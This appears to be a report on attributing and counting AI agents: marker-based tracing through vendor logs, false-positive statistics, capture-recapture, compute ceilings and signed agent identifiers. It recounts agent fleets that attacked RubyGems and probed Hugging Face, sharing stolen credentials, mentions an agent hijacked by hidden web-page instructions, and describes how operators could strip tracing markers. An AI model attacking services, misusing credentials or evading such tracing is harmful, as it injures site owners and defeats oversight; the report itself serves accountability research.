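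Outsiders can sometimes identify the company behind an agent without seeing the company's logs. In May 2026, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages in two days to RubyGems, a public repository of software for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days. Four months later, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents, based mainly on the packages themselves. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, but that is weak evidence because anyone can choose such a name.

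The agents' methods were better evidence of who ran them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that agents using RubyGems accessed 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents in another incident on a German wiki. The files the agents sought in May were different but similar in kind, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web service the wiki agents also used heavily. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own.

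Two people quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* said that OpenAI's staff had not recognised the attack as theirs until the outside researchers found it. If that is right, a company can run the agents behind an attack for months without knowing it. The researchers' method identified the operator because OpenAI was also the vendor. If one of OpenAI's customers had been running the agents, the same evidence might have led only to the vendor.

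### Giving the vendor something to search for

Chocron and colleagues call the distinctive content a canary, but "marker" is plainer. Suppose a dating site discovers that an agent is running a romance scam, and the site's abuse team takes over for the intended victim in one of the conversations.

1. The team writes a reply that contains the markers, and keeps its choice of markers secret.
2. It records when the agent received the reply and sets a search window around that time, wide enough to allow for queues and for differences between clocks.
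3. It sends the markers and the window to every participating vendor, because it doesn't know whose model the agent uses.
4. Each vendor searches the inputs of all the sessions that were active in the window, and ranks those that contain enough of the markers.
5. The vendor looks up the accounts behind the matching sessions. It can act against an account itself, or return the result for further investigation or legal action.

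The operator doesn't have to register its agents or cooperate, and the abuse team doesn't see the conversations of unrelated customers. The amount of work in the search depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the vendor's whole log.

Tracing an agent is easiest when the investigator can write to it directly. If the agent chooses whom to contact, the investigator has to leave marked content where it is likely to go next. This is easy to predict if the agent keeps returning to one page or is working through a company's staff list, but harder if it only favours a certain type of target. A file that triggers an alert when read can supply the time it was read. If the investigator guesses wrong, the agent never reads the marked content and the search misses the agent, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

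### Exact text and meaning

The simplest marker is a string that appears nowhere else, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The vendor only has to search its sessions for that string. A long random code is extremely unlikely to match an unrelated session, but if the marker is on a public page, other agents may read it too, so the investigator should give each visitor a different code.

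Ordinary software can also corrupt or remove the string before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe a code incorrectly, and an agent that summarises web pages may leave it out. A malicious operator can have software rewrite everything the agent receives.

Markers of meaning are harder to remove because they are properties of the content rather than particular words. An angry customer's complaint, for example, usually still sounds angry after it is paraphrased. In a phone call, the marker could be the caller's mood or way of talking, and on a web page it could be the page's purpose or layout. The vendor detects these markers with a classifier trained to recognise each property.

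Many customers are angry, so a single property like anger can't identify a session. The investigator draws *k* properties at random from a list, and the vendor reports a match if it finds at least *m* of them. For conversations, Chocron and colleagues used a list of 30 writing patterns. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, and an operator who has the whole list still doesn't know which five to look for.

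Suppose *k* is 5, the classifier finds each planted property 90% of the time, and it also finds each property in 10% of unrelated sessions. If the properties are independent, the choice of *m* has these effects:

| Properties required (*m*) | Marked sessions that match | Unrelated sessions that match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

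Requiring every property to match would miss two in five marked sessions. Requiring only three would catch nearly all of them but produce more false matches. Real properties often occur together. For example, a page that looks like a shop probably also looks like a catalogue, so the false-positive rate can be much higher than the calculated rate. Chocron and colleagues therefore measured it in each setting.

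### What the tests found

When nothing altered the exact-text markers, the search recovered every one that the researchers put into a conversation or a response from a test server. When they added software that removed anything resembling a tracking identifier, about 90% of markers in filenames still reached the model, compared with 24% of those in page metadata. Markers in filenames probably survived more often because changing a filename can break a link that the agent needs.

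The researchers tested markers of meaning on conversations, web pages and cyberattacks. The conversations were synthetic, with twelve turns each, and came from a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the cyber setting, an agent tried to break into 15 purpose-built websites and retrieve a hidden piece of text from each. With five markers per session, the results were:

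| Setting | Markers required | Marked sessions recovered | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The recovery rates are similar, but the strength of the evidence for them differs. The cyber figure appears to be 27 of 28 sessions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 82% to 99%. Its false-positive rate comes from just 150 unmarked sessions. The conversation experiment used about 180,000 unmarked conversations, so chance has little effect on its false-positive rate. The web false-positive rate is high partly because of the chosen threshold. Requiring all five markers reduced it to 2.0% but also lowered recovery to 86.3%.

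Some features of the tests may have made recovery easier than it would be in practice. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find the markers. The researchers ran no length-matched controls, so they can't say how much the extra length helped. In the conversation test, the same language model wrote the conversations and inserted the markers. Real people may express the same properties less clearly.

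A malicious operator can also try to remove the markers. General rephrasing had little effect on web pages and reduced recovery somewhat in conversations. Rewriting by software that knew the full list of possible properties was much more effective. It cut recovery sharply in conversations, less in the cyber setting, and only slightly on web pages, which repeat the same information in headings, menus and text.

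This rewriting can make the agent less useful. In conversations with nine markers, it doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. A scam agent is less convincing if it loses its victim's name. In most of the cyber tests, agents solved fewer challenges when the software rewrote what they read, but these results are noisy. The agent solved 46% of challenges on unmarked pages, while on marked pages without rewriting it solved 50% with three markers and 21% with five.

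An operator could instead discard any input that might contain enough markers. Because they don't know which markers the investigator chose, they have to count every property on the list. In one test, this would have meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations. An operator who sends thousands of scam messages might accept that loss, but one who needs a particular target to reply probably could not.

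### From 200 candidates to one

A false-positive rate that looks low can still produce a long list of suspects. In the conversation test, using nine markers and requiring six reduced the rate to 0.20%, with 79% recovery. If 100,000 unrelated sessions are active in the search window, about

100,000 × 0.002 = 200

of them will match. Even if the right session also matches, it is one of about 201 on the list. At the 1.5% rate in the table, there would be about 1,500 false candidates.

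A second test with new markers can shorten the list. If errors in the two tests are independent, the chance that an unrelated session matches both times is 0.002 × 0.002, or 4 in a million. Among 100,000 sessions, that is an average of 0.4 false candidates. But the right session also has to match twice, and the chance of that is only 0.79 × 0.79, or 62%. Running three tests and accepting any session that matches at least two solves most of this problem.

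| Rule | Chance of finding the right session | Average number of false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 79% | 200 |
| Both of two tests | 62% | 0.4 |
| At least two of three tests | 89% | 1.2 |

However, the errors may not be independent. A company whose agents spend all day answering angry customers could falsely match several times for the same reason. If a tenth of the 200 false candidates matched again, 20 would remain instead of 0.4. Drawing a new set of markers each time should help. Chocron and colleagues found that, with nine markers and a threshold of five, a marked conversation matched a different set only 1.9% of the time. But this result doesn't show how often one unrelated customer would match in repeated tests, which an investigator would need to know.

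The vendor's log also includes the model's outputs, so the abuse team could send the vendor the scam agent's next reply and ask which of the 200 sessions produced it. A long, distinctive reply would probably identify the session, unless the operator's software had rewritten the reply before sending it.

### What repeated traces reveal about a fleet

Tracing can also link agents to each other. Suppose the dating site suspects that three profiles belong to one operator. It puts different markers in a conversation with each, and the vendor finds the same account behind all three. If each of the 100,000 unrelated sessions belongs to a separate account and the errors are independent, then on average 0.0008 accounts would appear in all three sets of results by chance. A shared result would be much stronger evidence than similar wording or posting times.

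Matches to large accounts should be treated more cautiously, because these accounts have more chances to match by accident. At a 0.20% false-positive rate, an unrelated account with 100 sessions in the window has an 18% chance of at least one match. With 1,000 sessions, the chance is 86%, and the chance of appearing in all three searches is about 65%. A popular customer-service company could therefore look like the common operator of three scams it had nothing to do with. The vendor should compare an account's number of matches with the number expected for its size, or confirm the result with exact-text markers.

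If the traces instead lead to three different accounts, those accounts may still belong to one operator, who may have accounts with several vendors or many accounts with one. A trace finds only the account the agent was using when it read the marker. The vendor can then look for the operator's other accounts, but may not find those at another vendor.

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. They used two OpenAI models and took part in several separate test runs, so tracing one agent to its session, or even to its test run, would have missed many of the others.

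A marker that agents pass to each other could reveal more of the agents involved. OpenAI's agents shared information by leaving notes on an internal server, and the agent that found the 14 Hugging Face credentials posted them there for others to use. If one of the credentials had been a decoy with a unique code, OpenAI could have searched for every session that handled it. The search would have had to cover several days, not just the few minutes around the first use. It would also have found agents that read the note and did nothing with it, so a match would have shown that an agent was connected to the attack, but not that it took part.

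### Between the account and the operator

A vendor account is a more direct link to the operator than anything the victim can see, but its registered holder may not be the operator. Someone may have stolen the account's key, as could have happened with the OpenAI keys exposed on Moltbook. The account may belong to a reseller that serves many customers through it. The registered name may also be false if the vendor doesn't check identities carefully.

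Even when the account holder is the operator, someone else may have caused the harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page and starts sending out private data. The trace correctly finds the operator's account, but the person who wrote the instructions caused the attack. The vendor would have good reason to stop the agent at once but much less reason to ban the operator.

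The method doesn't work if the operator runs the model on its own machines, because there is no vendor log to search. It can work for an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, if a hosting company runs it and keeps logs. Chocron and colleagues argue that tracing agents that run on hosted models is still important, because these models are convenient and offer the best capabilities. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets.

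Serious attackers don't have to depend on vendors, though. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own infrastructure, after vendors' safeguards had blocked its requests. If a victim can run a model that can reconstruct a complex attack, some attackers presumably can too. When a search fails, self-hosting is therefore a realistic explanation, but the search may also have missed a marker, or a vendor may not have taken part.

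### Permission, log retention and wrongful attribution

Chocron and colleagues would restrict search requests to authorised parties, such as police, platform abuse teams and infrastructure providers, that have a legitimate reason. The vendor would authenticate, limit and record the requests. It would also keep each request secret from the operator, who might otherwise switch accounts before the search was complete.

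That is a broad group, and some of its members could misuse the system. A shop could try to find out which rival was monitoring its prices, or a company could try to identify a journalist whose agent was reading its website. The vendor can't tell from a set of markers whether an agent has done harm, so it should also ask for evidence of harm. It could also withhold the account holder's name unless the requester obtained it through legal process. The victim could then get a harmful agent stopped without learning who ran it.

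The protocol relies on the vendor to search honestly, which is harder to assume when the vendor's own agents are under suspicion. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, argued that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its logs or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. The account from the two anonymous sources supports the first explanation. Outsiders can't verify that without access to OpenAI's records, so a suspected vendor's report that it found nothing should carry less weight unless an independent auditor can repeat the search.

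A search also works only if the vendor still has the logs. The RubyGems researchers published their findings four months after the attack. If a customer's agents had been responsible and the vendor deleted its logs after 30 days, the vendor would have had nothing left to search. Markers of meaning may leave even less time, because the proposed system keeps the data its classifiers need in a short-lived cache. Keeping everything for longer would help with old incidents, but it would put every customer's conversations at greater risk of leaking in order to trace a few agents. If a request arrives before the logs are deleted, a reasonable compromise is to preserve only the matching sessions until the investigation ends.

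Wrongful attribution can also be deliberate. A scammer who suspects a message contains markers could frame a shop by forwarding the message to its customer-service agent. Chocron and colleagues assume that an attacker can't force an honest vendor to return a false match, but here the match would be genuine because the markers would be in the shop's session. Comparing outputs would help clear the shop, because its agent would not have written the scammer's replies.

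How much evidence a vendor needs should depend on what it plans to do. Preserving the logs of 200 matching sessions does little harm even if most are innocent, provided nobody reads more than necessary. Suspending 200 accounts to stop one scam could shut down 199 or more legitimate services. Before suspending an account or giving its holder's name to the police, the vendor should have a second independent match or a matching output, and a person should check whether someone stole the key or redirected the agent.

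## How accurately can one operator's agents be counted?

A trace or a cluster can show that certain agents belong to one operator, but usually not how many more that operator runs. Investigators have to estimate the total from the agents they see. These estimates can be several times too high or too low, often because the investigator counted something other than what they meant to count.

### Ever seen, per hour and running now

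Suppose an operator starts 600 sessions an hour around the clock, and each is a single instance that runs for ten minutes. The 600 an hour is a flow, and the number of instances running at any one moment is a stock. The number of identities a website has ever recorded is a running total, which can only grow.

Little's law connects the flow to the stock:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of instances running, *λ* is the rate at which sessions start, and *W* is their average length. If 600 sessions start each hour and last ten minutes (one-sixth of an hour) on average, then an average of 100 instances are running.

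The law holds no matter how irregularly sessions start, as long as the number running doesn't keep rising or falling over the period. However, *W* has to be the mean session length. If 590 of the 600 sessions take five minutes and the other ten take five hours, using the median of five minutes gives an average of 50 running instances. The mean is 9.9 minutes, which gives the true average of 99, about half of them from the ten long sessions. Someone who logged only one hour of activity would never see a whole long session, and could easily leave them all out.

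Little's law doesn't give the number of identities. If an average of 100 instances are running and the operator opens a new account for every session, a website that all the agents visit will record 14,400 accounts in a day and 100,800 in a week. If the operator reuses the same 100 accounts for the same sessions, the website will record only 100 in a week.

### What botnet researchers found

Researchers had the same difficulty counting botnets, which are networks of computers that a criminal controls through malicious software. One study found botnets of up to 350,000 machines, while another suggested that they rarely exceeded a few thousand. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) concluded in *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* that the studies disagreed largely because they counted differently. One botnet that they tracked had about 48,500 members over the whole period,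 but no more than 3,000 were on its server at once. They recommended that anyone who publishes a botnet's size also explain the counting method and its weaknesses.

The machines in a botnet called Torpig contacted a different web domain each week for instructions. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009) registered some of these domains before the criminals did, so for ten days the infected machines reported to them.

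Each machine sent an identifier calculated from details of its hard disk. Some machines shared an identifier, so the researchers combined it with other details, such as the operating system version. After removing 114 machines that probably belonged to other researchers or curious visitors, they counted 182,800 machines. Those machines had used 1,247,642 IP addresses, nearly seven times as many. On average, 48,532 machines were online at once.

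The address count was too high because internet providers often give customers new addresses. One machine had 694 in ten days. The overcount varied by country, with about 13 addresses per machine in Germany and three in the United States. A ranking by addresses would have put Italy and Germany first, although the United States had the most infected machines.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. In one part of the Torpig data, 9,336 machines shared 2,753 addresses, so an address count would have been too low by a factor of 3.4.

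Shorter observation periods reduce the error from changing addresses. Addresses outnumbered Torpig machines by about 1% in an average hour, but the difference was 36.5% over a day. An hourly count of addresses is therefore a good measure of how many machines are online, though it misses any that are switched off.

Both errors can be severe for AI agents. Fayolle and colleagues found that some cloud agents reached their test sites through dozens of networks, while ChatGPT Agent always used the same one. A disk-based identifier like Torpig's might not help either, because virtual machines (simulated computers running on a shared server) often have the same disk model and serial number by default. If an operator runs each agent in a copy of one virtual machine, the whole fleet could look like a single computer.

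### Correcting for changing addresses

If researchers know how often machines change IP addresses, they can correct their counts for those changes. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for doing this. A machine that keeps each address for *d* days will use about 1 + *T*/*d* addresses in *T* days. If addresses last one day, each machine uses about eight in a week, so 8,000 addresses suggest 1,000 machines. The full method uses separate address lifetimes for each internet provider's network.

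The researchers tested the method on measurement devices that volunteers host around the world. Each device has a permanent identifier, so the researchers knew how many there were. The table shows each estimate divided by the true number.

| Method | One day | One week | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every address | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 |
| Count the most addresses active at once | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
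| Correct for address lifetimes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Counting the addresses active at once worked well because these devices are almost always on. When the researchers simulated an observer with a 30% chance of seeing each device in any hour, this method counted only 32% of the devices in a day, but the corrected estimate was still 95% of the true number.

However, the correction assumes that each machine is present throughout the period. Seven machines that each appear on a different day would look like one machine that changed its address daily. Agents that run for ten minutes are an extreme case, and for them the method would come closer to the number running at once than to the total number that ran.

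Its confidence intervals allow for chance variation in how long addresses last, but not for machines that come and go. In some of the simulations, the true number was outside the intervals. They also don't account for shared addresses. Böck and colleagues know of no way to count the machines behind one address unless each machine has its own identifier.

### Two agent populations with many sizes

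Security companies have tried to count copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by scanning the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 copies exposed to the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. SecurityScorecard then found 40,214 copies on 28,663 IP addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Counting only IP addresses would have missed more than a quarter of the copies.

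Later figures are harder to reconcile. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's February figure of 135,000 with 63,070 in a Censys scan on 31 March, and concludes that visible exposure fell by about 53%. It cautions that the fall doesn't show that operators secured their machines. Comparing two companies' scans is also weak evidence that exposure fell at all, because counts from the same period can differ widely. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of around 500,000 exposed copies in late March, eight times the Censys figure.

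The scans also miss any copy of OpenClaw that doesn't accept connections from the internet, and by default it doesn't. If an operator closes the relevant port, the agent drops out of the count but keeps running. Even a scan that found every installation would not show how many sessions each one runs or which ones have the same operator.

Counts of Moltbook's agents differ even more. The site had 1.6 million registered agents, but Lu and colleagues found only 174,458 in three months of posts and comments. Their data included profiles for 149,574 agents, 52,723 of which had a verified X identifier.

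In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the security firm Zenity counted the agents that would visit a website by publishing posts that encouraged them to follow a link. In under a week, the site received about 1,600 visits from just over 1,000 IP addresses.

Zenity Labs reasonably treats this as a lower bound. Each post stayed near the top of the feed of new posts for about five to ten minutes, while agents checked the site every 30 minutes by default. An agent on that schedule had between a one in six and a one in three chance of seeing a given post, and might still ignore the link. The result is compatible with 174,458 agents having been active over three months, but it does not support the idea that 1.6 million were running.

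People who publish counts may also prefer large ones. eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses* reports that the European Union's network security agency found strong incentives to exaggerate the size of botnets. A company that sells security scans, or a social network that wants attention, could have similar incentives to overstate the number of agents.

### Estimating the agents nobody saw

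Capture–recapture is a way to estimate a whole population from two incomplete samples. Ecologists use it for animals, and statistical agencies use it to check how many people a census missed. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, give the standard formula:

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples and *m* is the number that appear in both. Suppose a shop identifies 200 of an operator's customer accounts on Monday and 150 on Thursday, with 30 in both samples. The estimate is 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 accounts. Thirty of Thursday's 150 accounts, or 20%, had already appeared on Monday. If Monday's 200 accounts were also 20% of the operator's total, the total is about 1,000.

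With samples this small, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 760 to 1,360. The interval is valid only if several assumptions hold, and a fleet of agents can violate all of them.

The shop has to recognise an account when it returns. If the operator replaces half its accounts between Monday and Thursday but keeps the total at 1,000, the overlap falls to about 15 and the estimate doubles to 2,000. False matches lower the estimate. Comparing 200 accounts with 150 involves 30,000 pairs, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds about 30 matches, which raises the apparent overlap to 60 and reduces the estimate to 500.

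The population also has to stay the same between samples, which is a serious problem for counting instances. Suppose 100 instances are running at any time, each lasts exactly ten minutes, and the starts are evenly spaced. An investigator samples 50, waits five minutes and samples another 50. By then half of the first 50 have finished, and the second sample will include about 12.5 of the 25 that remain. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 12.5 = 200, although only 100 were running at either time and only 150 ran in total over the five minutes.

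Some accounts may be much easier to see than others, which makes the estimate too low because the same accounts keep reappearing. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 accounts visit popular pages and have a 50% chance of appearing in each sample, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. Each sample will contain about 140 accounts, with about 52 in both, so the estimate is only 377. Dasylva and colleagues require only one of the two samples to give every account an equal chance of appearing, so one random sample would remove the bias, but a shop can't draw a random sample of accounts it has never seen.

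If every account is equally hard to see, the formula isn't biased in this way, but the two samples may overlap too little for it to be usable. Samples of 20 and 15 from 1,000 accounts would usually have none in common. The estimate also leaves out accounts that never visit the shop, because they can't appear in either sample.

The first sample must not affect the second. If the shop blocks the accounts it identifies on Monday, none will return on Thursday, and the formula divides by zero. The accounts must also behave independently of one another, which is unlikely when one schedule controls them all. If the 30 accounts that appear in both samples are three groups of ten that always act together, the shop has closer to three independent observations than 30, and the true range of uncertainty is much wider than 760 to 1,360.

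Even a good estimate would be a number of accounts. If each agent uses five, 1,000 accounts mean 200 agents.

### A ceiling from computing capacity

Computing power sets a maximum on the number of instances an operator can run at once, whereas traffic beyond a rate limit only proves a minimum number of identities. The maximum is the number of tokens the available hardware can generate each second divided by the number each instance generates. If an operator's hardware can produce 2 million tokens a second and each instance writes 50, at most 2,000,000 / 50 = 40,000 instances can be writing at once.

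The operator may be running far fewer, because hardware can stand idle, train models or answer ordinary questions. The figure also limits only how many instances can write at the same time. If each writes a tenth of the time and waits for the rest, the same hardware could support 400,000 open sessions.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides figures for a worldwide version of this calculation. It estimates how many tokens per second could be produced if all 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran a large open-weight model like Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens per second, so dividing the totals by 35 gives the maximum number of instances that could be writing at once.

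| Text the model reads per request | Output tokens per second | Most instances writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | About 14 million |

The ceiling varies by a factor of 40 depending on how much each instance has to read. Agents on long tasks tend to read a lot, so the lower rows are more relevant to them. The ceiling also depends on the model, since the same chips could serve many more copies of a smaller one.

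For a single operator, the ceiling may be too high to be useful. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet of about 10,000 agents averaged roughly 410,000 tokens a second. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, one rack of 72 chips could produce about that many with short requests, while the longest requests would require about 40 racks. OpenAI's model may need much more hardware, but an inspector who found a few dozen racks still could not rule out a fleet of thousands.

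Other estimates measure capacity in "digital workers" rather than instances. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put the number at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It divides about 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens needed to match one person's working day.

The interval is wide partly because the number of tokens that equals one person's working day is so uncertain. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in a working day, 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to about 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that would fill a person's day gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The same 19 trillion tokens would keep about 4.4 million instances writing continuously at 50 tokens a second.

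01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, estimates that the world's compute could support about 6.8 million digital employees based on chips, 8 million based on vendors' revenue and 15.4 million based on electricity. The chip-based figure is slightly lower than Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone five months earlier. Total capacity can't have been smaller than one company's share of it, so either the two estimates use different definitions of a worker or at least one is wrong.

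### Who can count what

No outsider sees every unit, and each has its own reasons to count too many or too few.

| Observer | What it can count directly | Why its count of agents may be too low | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Sessions and customer accounts on its own site | Agents may go elsewhere or share an account | One agent may use many accounts |
| Vendor | Accounts, keys, model calls and tokens | The operator may use other vendors or its own hardware | A reseller's account may carry other operators' agents |
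| Cloud host | Rented machines and how long they run | One machine may run many agents | Some machines may run none |
| Operator | Sessions and instances in its own logs | Staff may start agents that the logs don't cover | Crashed sessions may still look active |

The vendor can usually see more than any other outsider, but it may still have to work out which calls came from the same instance. Ten thousand model calls could come from 10,000 instances that made one call each, or from one instance that made them all. An agent often resends its conversation with each call, so the vendor can group each call with the earlier one whose text it repeats. This fails when the harness shortens or rewrites the conversation, which makes one instance look like several.

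A cloud host knows about its machines but may know nothing about the agents on them, unless hardware attestation shows what software the machines run. The company that owns the machines is often not the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes owners from users in its estimates because some AI developers mainly rent their computing power. A regulator who asked only about the chips a developer owns could therefore miss most of the chips it uses.

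Adding the observers' counts together can count the same agent twice, because an agent can call more than one vendor's models. If one vendor sees 3,000 of an operator's agents and another sees 2,000, the total could be anywhere from 3,000 to 5,000. To get a single figure, the vendors would have to compare records of individual agents, which requires an identifier that both can recognise.

The operator is in the best position to count its agents, but outsiders may have no way to check its count. It may want to report a small number to a regulator and a large one to investors. It can also be mistaken, as OpenAI may have been if its staff really didn't recognise the RubyGems attack as the work of its own agents.

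### When clusters merge or split

A false link can make different operators' fleets look like one, and a missed link can make one operator's fleet look like several. Either error changes how many operators there appear to be and how large their fleets appear, but not the number of accounts.

These errors can cancel out in the total and still do harm. Suppose a platform allows each operator 50 accounts. Operator A has 60, B has 40 and C has 20. The platform's software wrongly splits A into two clusters of 30 and merges B and C into one of 60. It reports three operators and 120 accounts, both correct. But it penalises B and C, which kept to the limit, and misses A, which exceeded it.

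A platform that knows its error rates can correct its estimate of a fleet's size. Suppose a cluster contains 80 accounts, and a careful check suggests that 75% of them, or 60, belong to the operator. If the software typically finds 60% of a fleet's accounts, the full fleet has about 60 / 0.6 = 100 accounts.

The second percentage is hard to measure because it depends on accounts that the software failed to find. The platform could create its own test fleet and see how much of it the software detects, but a real operator may hide its accounts better. If the software could be finding from 40% to 80% of a real fleet, the estimate ranges from 75 to 150 accounts. If the limit were 100, the platform could not tell whether the operator had exceeded it.

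## What do agent identifiers and registries prove about the operator?

Counting would be much easier if every agent carried a label with its operator's name. Cryptography can make such a label practically impossible to forge, and some agents already carry one. But a genuine label may name the vendor instead of the operator, and an operator can hold as many labels as issuers will give it. What a label proves about the operator depends mostly on who issued it and what they checked.

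### How an agent signs a request

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't make one.

Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses HTTP message signatures to identify automated visitors to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Suppose a price-comparison firm runs an agent and owns the domain prices.example.

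1. The firm generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on prices.example.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs a short text containing the domain of the site it is visiting, the address of prices.example, the times when the signature starts and expires, and a hash of the public key.
3. The website fetches the directory, finds the key with that hash and checks the signature.
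4. If the signature is valid, the site treats the directory's address as the visitor's identifier. It keeps a copy of the directory for later requests.

The site can then limit, allow or block that identifier, much as it would an IP address. The firm can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the identifier is the address, not the key.

The site also has to verify that the directory came from prices.example. It does this using a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers trust) confirms that a public key belongs to a domain. For an ordinary website certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is.

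If a signature covers only the site's domain, anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse the signature on any page of that site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

A stolen private key is a bigger problem. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate by announcing that it is no longer valid, but Web Bot Auth has no equivalent for agents' keys. The firm can only remove the public key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for up to a day, so a thief could pass as the firm's agent for that long after the firm removed the key.

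### The same key, a named owner, the only key

There are three claims that someone might want a credential to support:

- Continuity: this is the same key, or the same key-holder, as before.
- Ownership: this key belongs to operator X.
- Uniqueness: operator X has no other keys.

Web Bot Auth supports continuity well. It supports ownership only as far as a web address, and Meunier and Major state that a valid signature gives no information about who operates the agent. If a known company has publicly confirmed that prices.example is its domain, a site can link the agent to that company itself. The protocol isn't designed to establish uniqueness. An agent can abandon one address and set up another, and the draft is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

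A signature shows that the signer holds a key, but not whether the signer holds others, so it cannot prove on its own that an operator has only one identity. Only an issuer can prevent duplicates, by comparing each applicant with everyone it has already enrolled. Even then, an operator can get one credential from each issuer that a site accepts.

The number of signed identifiers is a poor estimate of the number of operators. If 1,000 agents visit a site using 40 directory addresses, one operator may have registered all 40 domains, or there may be far more than 40 operators if some of the addresses belong to vendors with many customers.

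Sites could link a fleet only if every agent carried the same operator identifier, whatever vendor, account or website it used, and the operator could not get a second one. The draft instead advises developers to give two agents separate keys and directories if they want sites to tell them apart, and to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless they really need them. This is good advice for privacy, but an operator who follows it may divide its fleet into parts that no site can connect.

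### Whose key is it?

Several of the best-known signers are vendors and hosting companies, not operators. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and Google signs some requests from its own agents under the address agent.bot.goog. Rijo reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which other companies use to run agents, signs browser traffic with a service key, although Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. Until it does, a site that receives 10,000 of these requests can verify that they came through Amazon, but can't tell whether they came from one customer or 10,000.

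Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells an illustration from Cloudflare in which Ezra, a personal assistant, runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Similarly, if a site treats a vendor's signature as an operator's, banning one abusive operator locks out all the vendor's other customers, perhaps millions of them.

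Amazon is also testing a way to tell agents apart when they share one set of permissions. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that gives each workload (a running piece of software) its own identity, which it can also present to outside services. This should help a company find out which of its agents did something. A website that saw only these identities would still need to find out which of them had the same owner.

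### An ID for every instance

Chan and colleagues proposed giving each AI instance, which they define as roughly a single chat session, its own ID. The ID combines a unique string that refers to the instance with a set of attributes, which can be any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

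An instance's attributes can include its past incidents, its safety test results, its system prompt and which other instances it created. Different parties would see different attributes. A hotel's booking system might be able to check that an agent has a safety certificate, while only a government authority could see the user's name.

Someone who receives an ID has to guard against three kinds of fraud. An attacker could alter the ID in transit, which an encrypted connection prevents, or invent one in a vendor's name, which the vendor's signature prevents. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different instance, so the vendor has to bind the ID to the particular output, for example by signing both together. The recipient must still trust whoever wrote the ID, because a vendor can sign a false statement.

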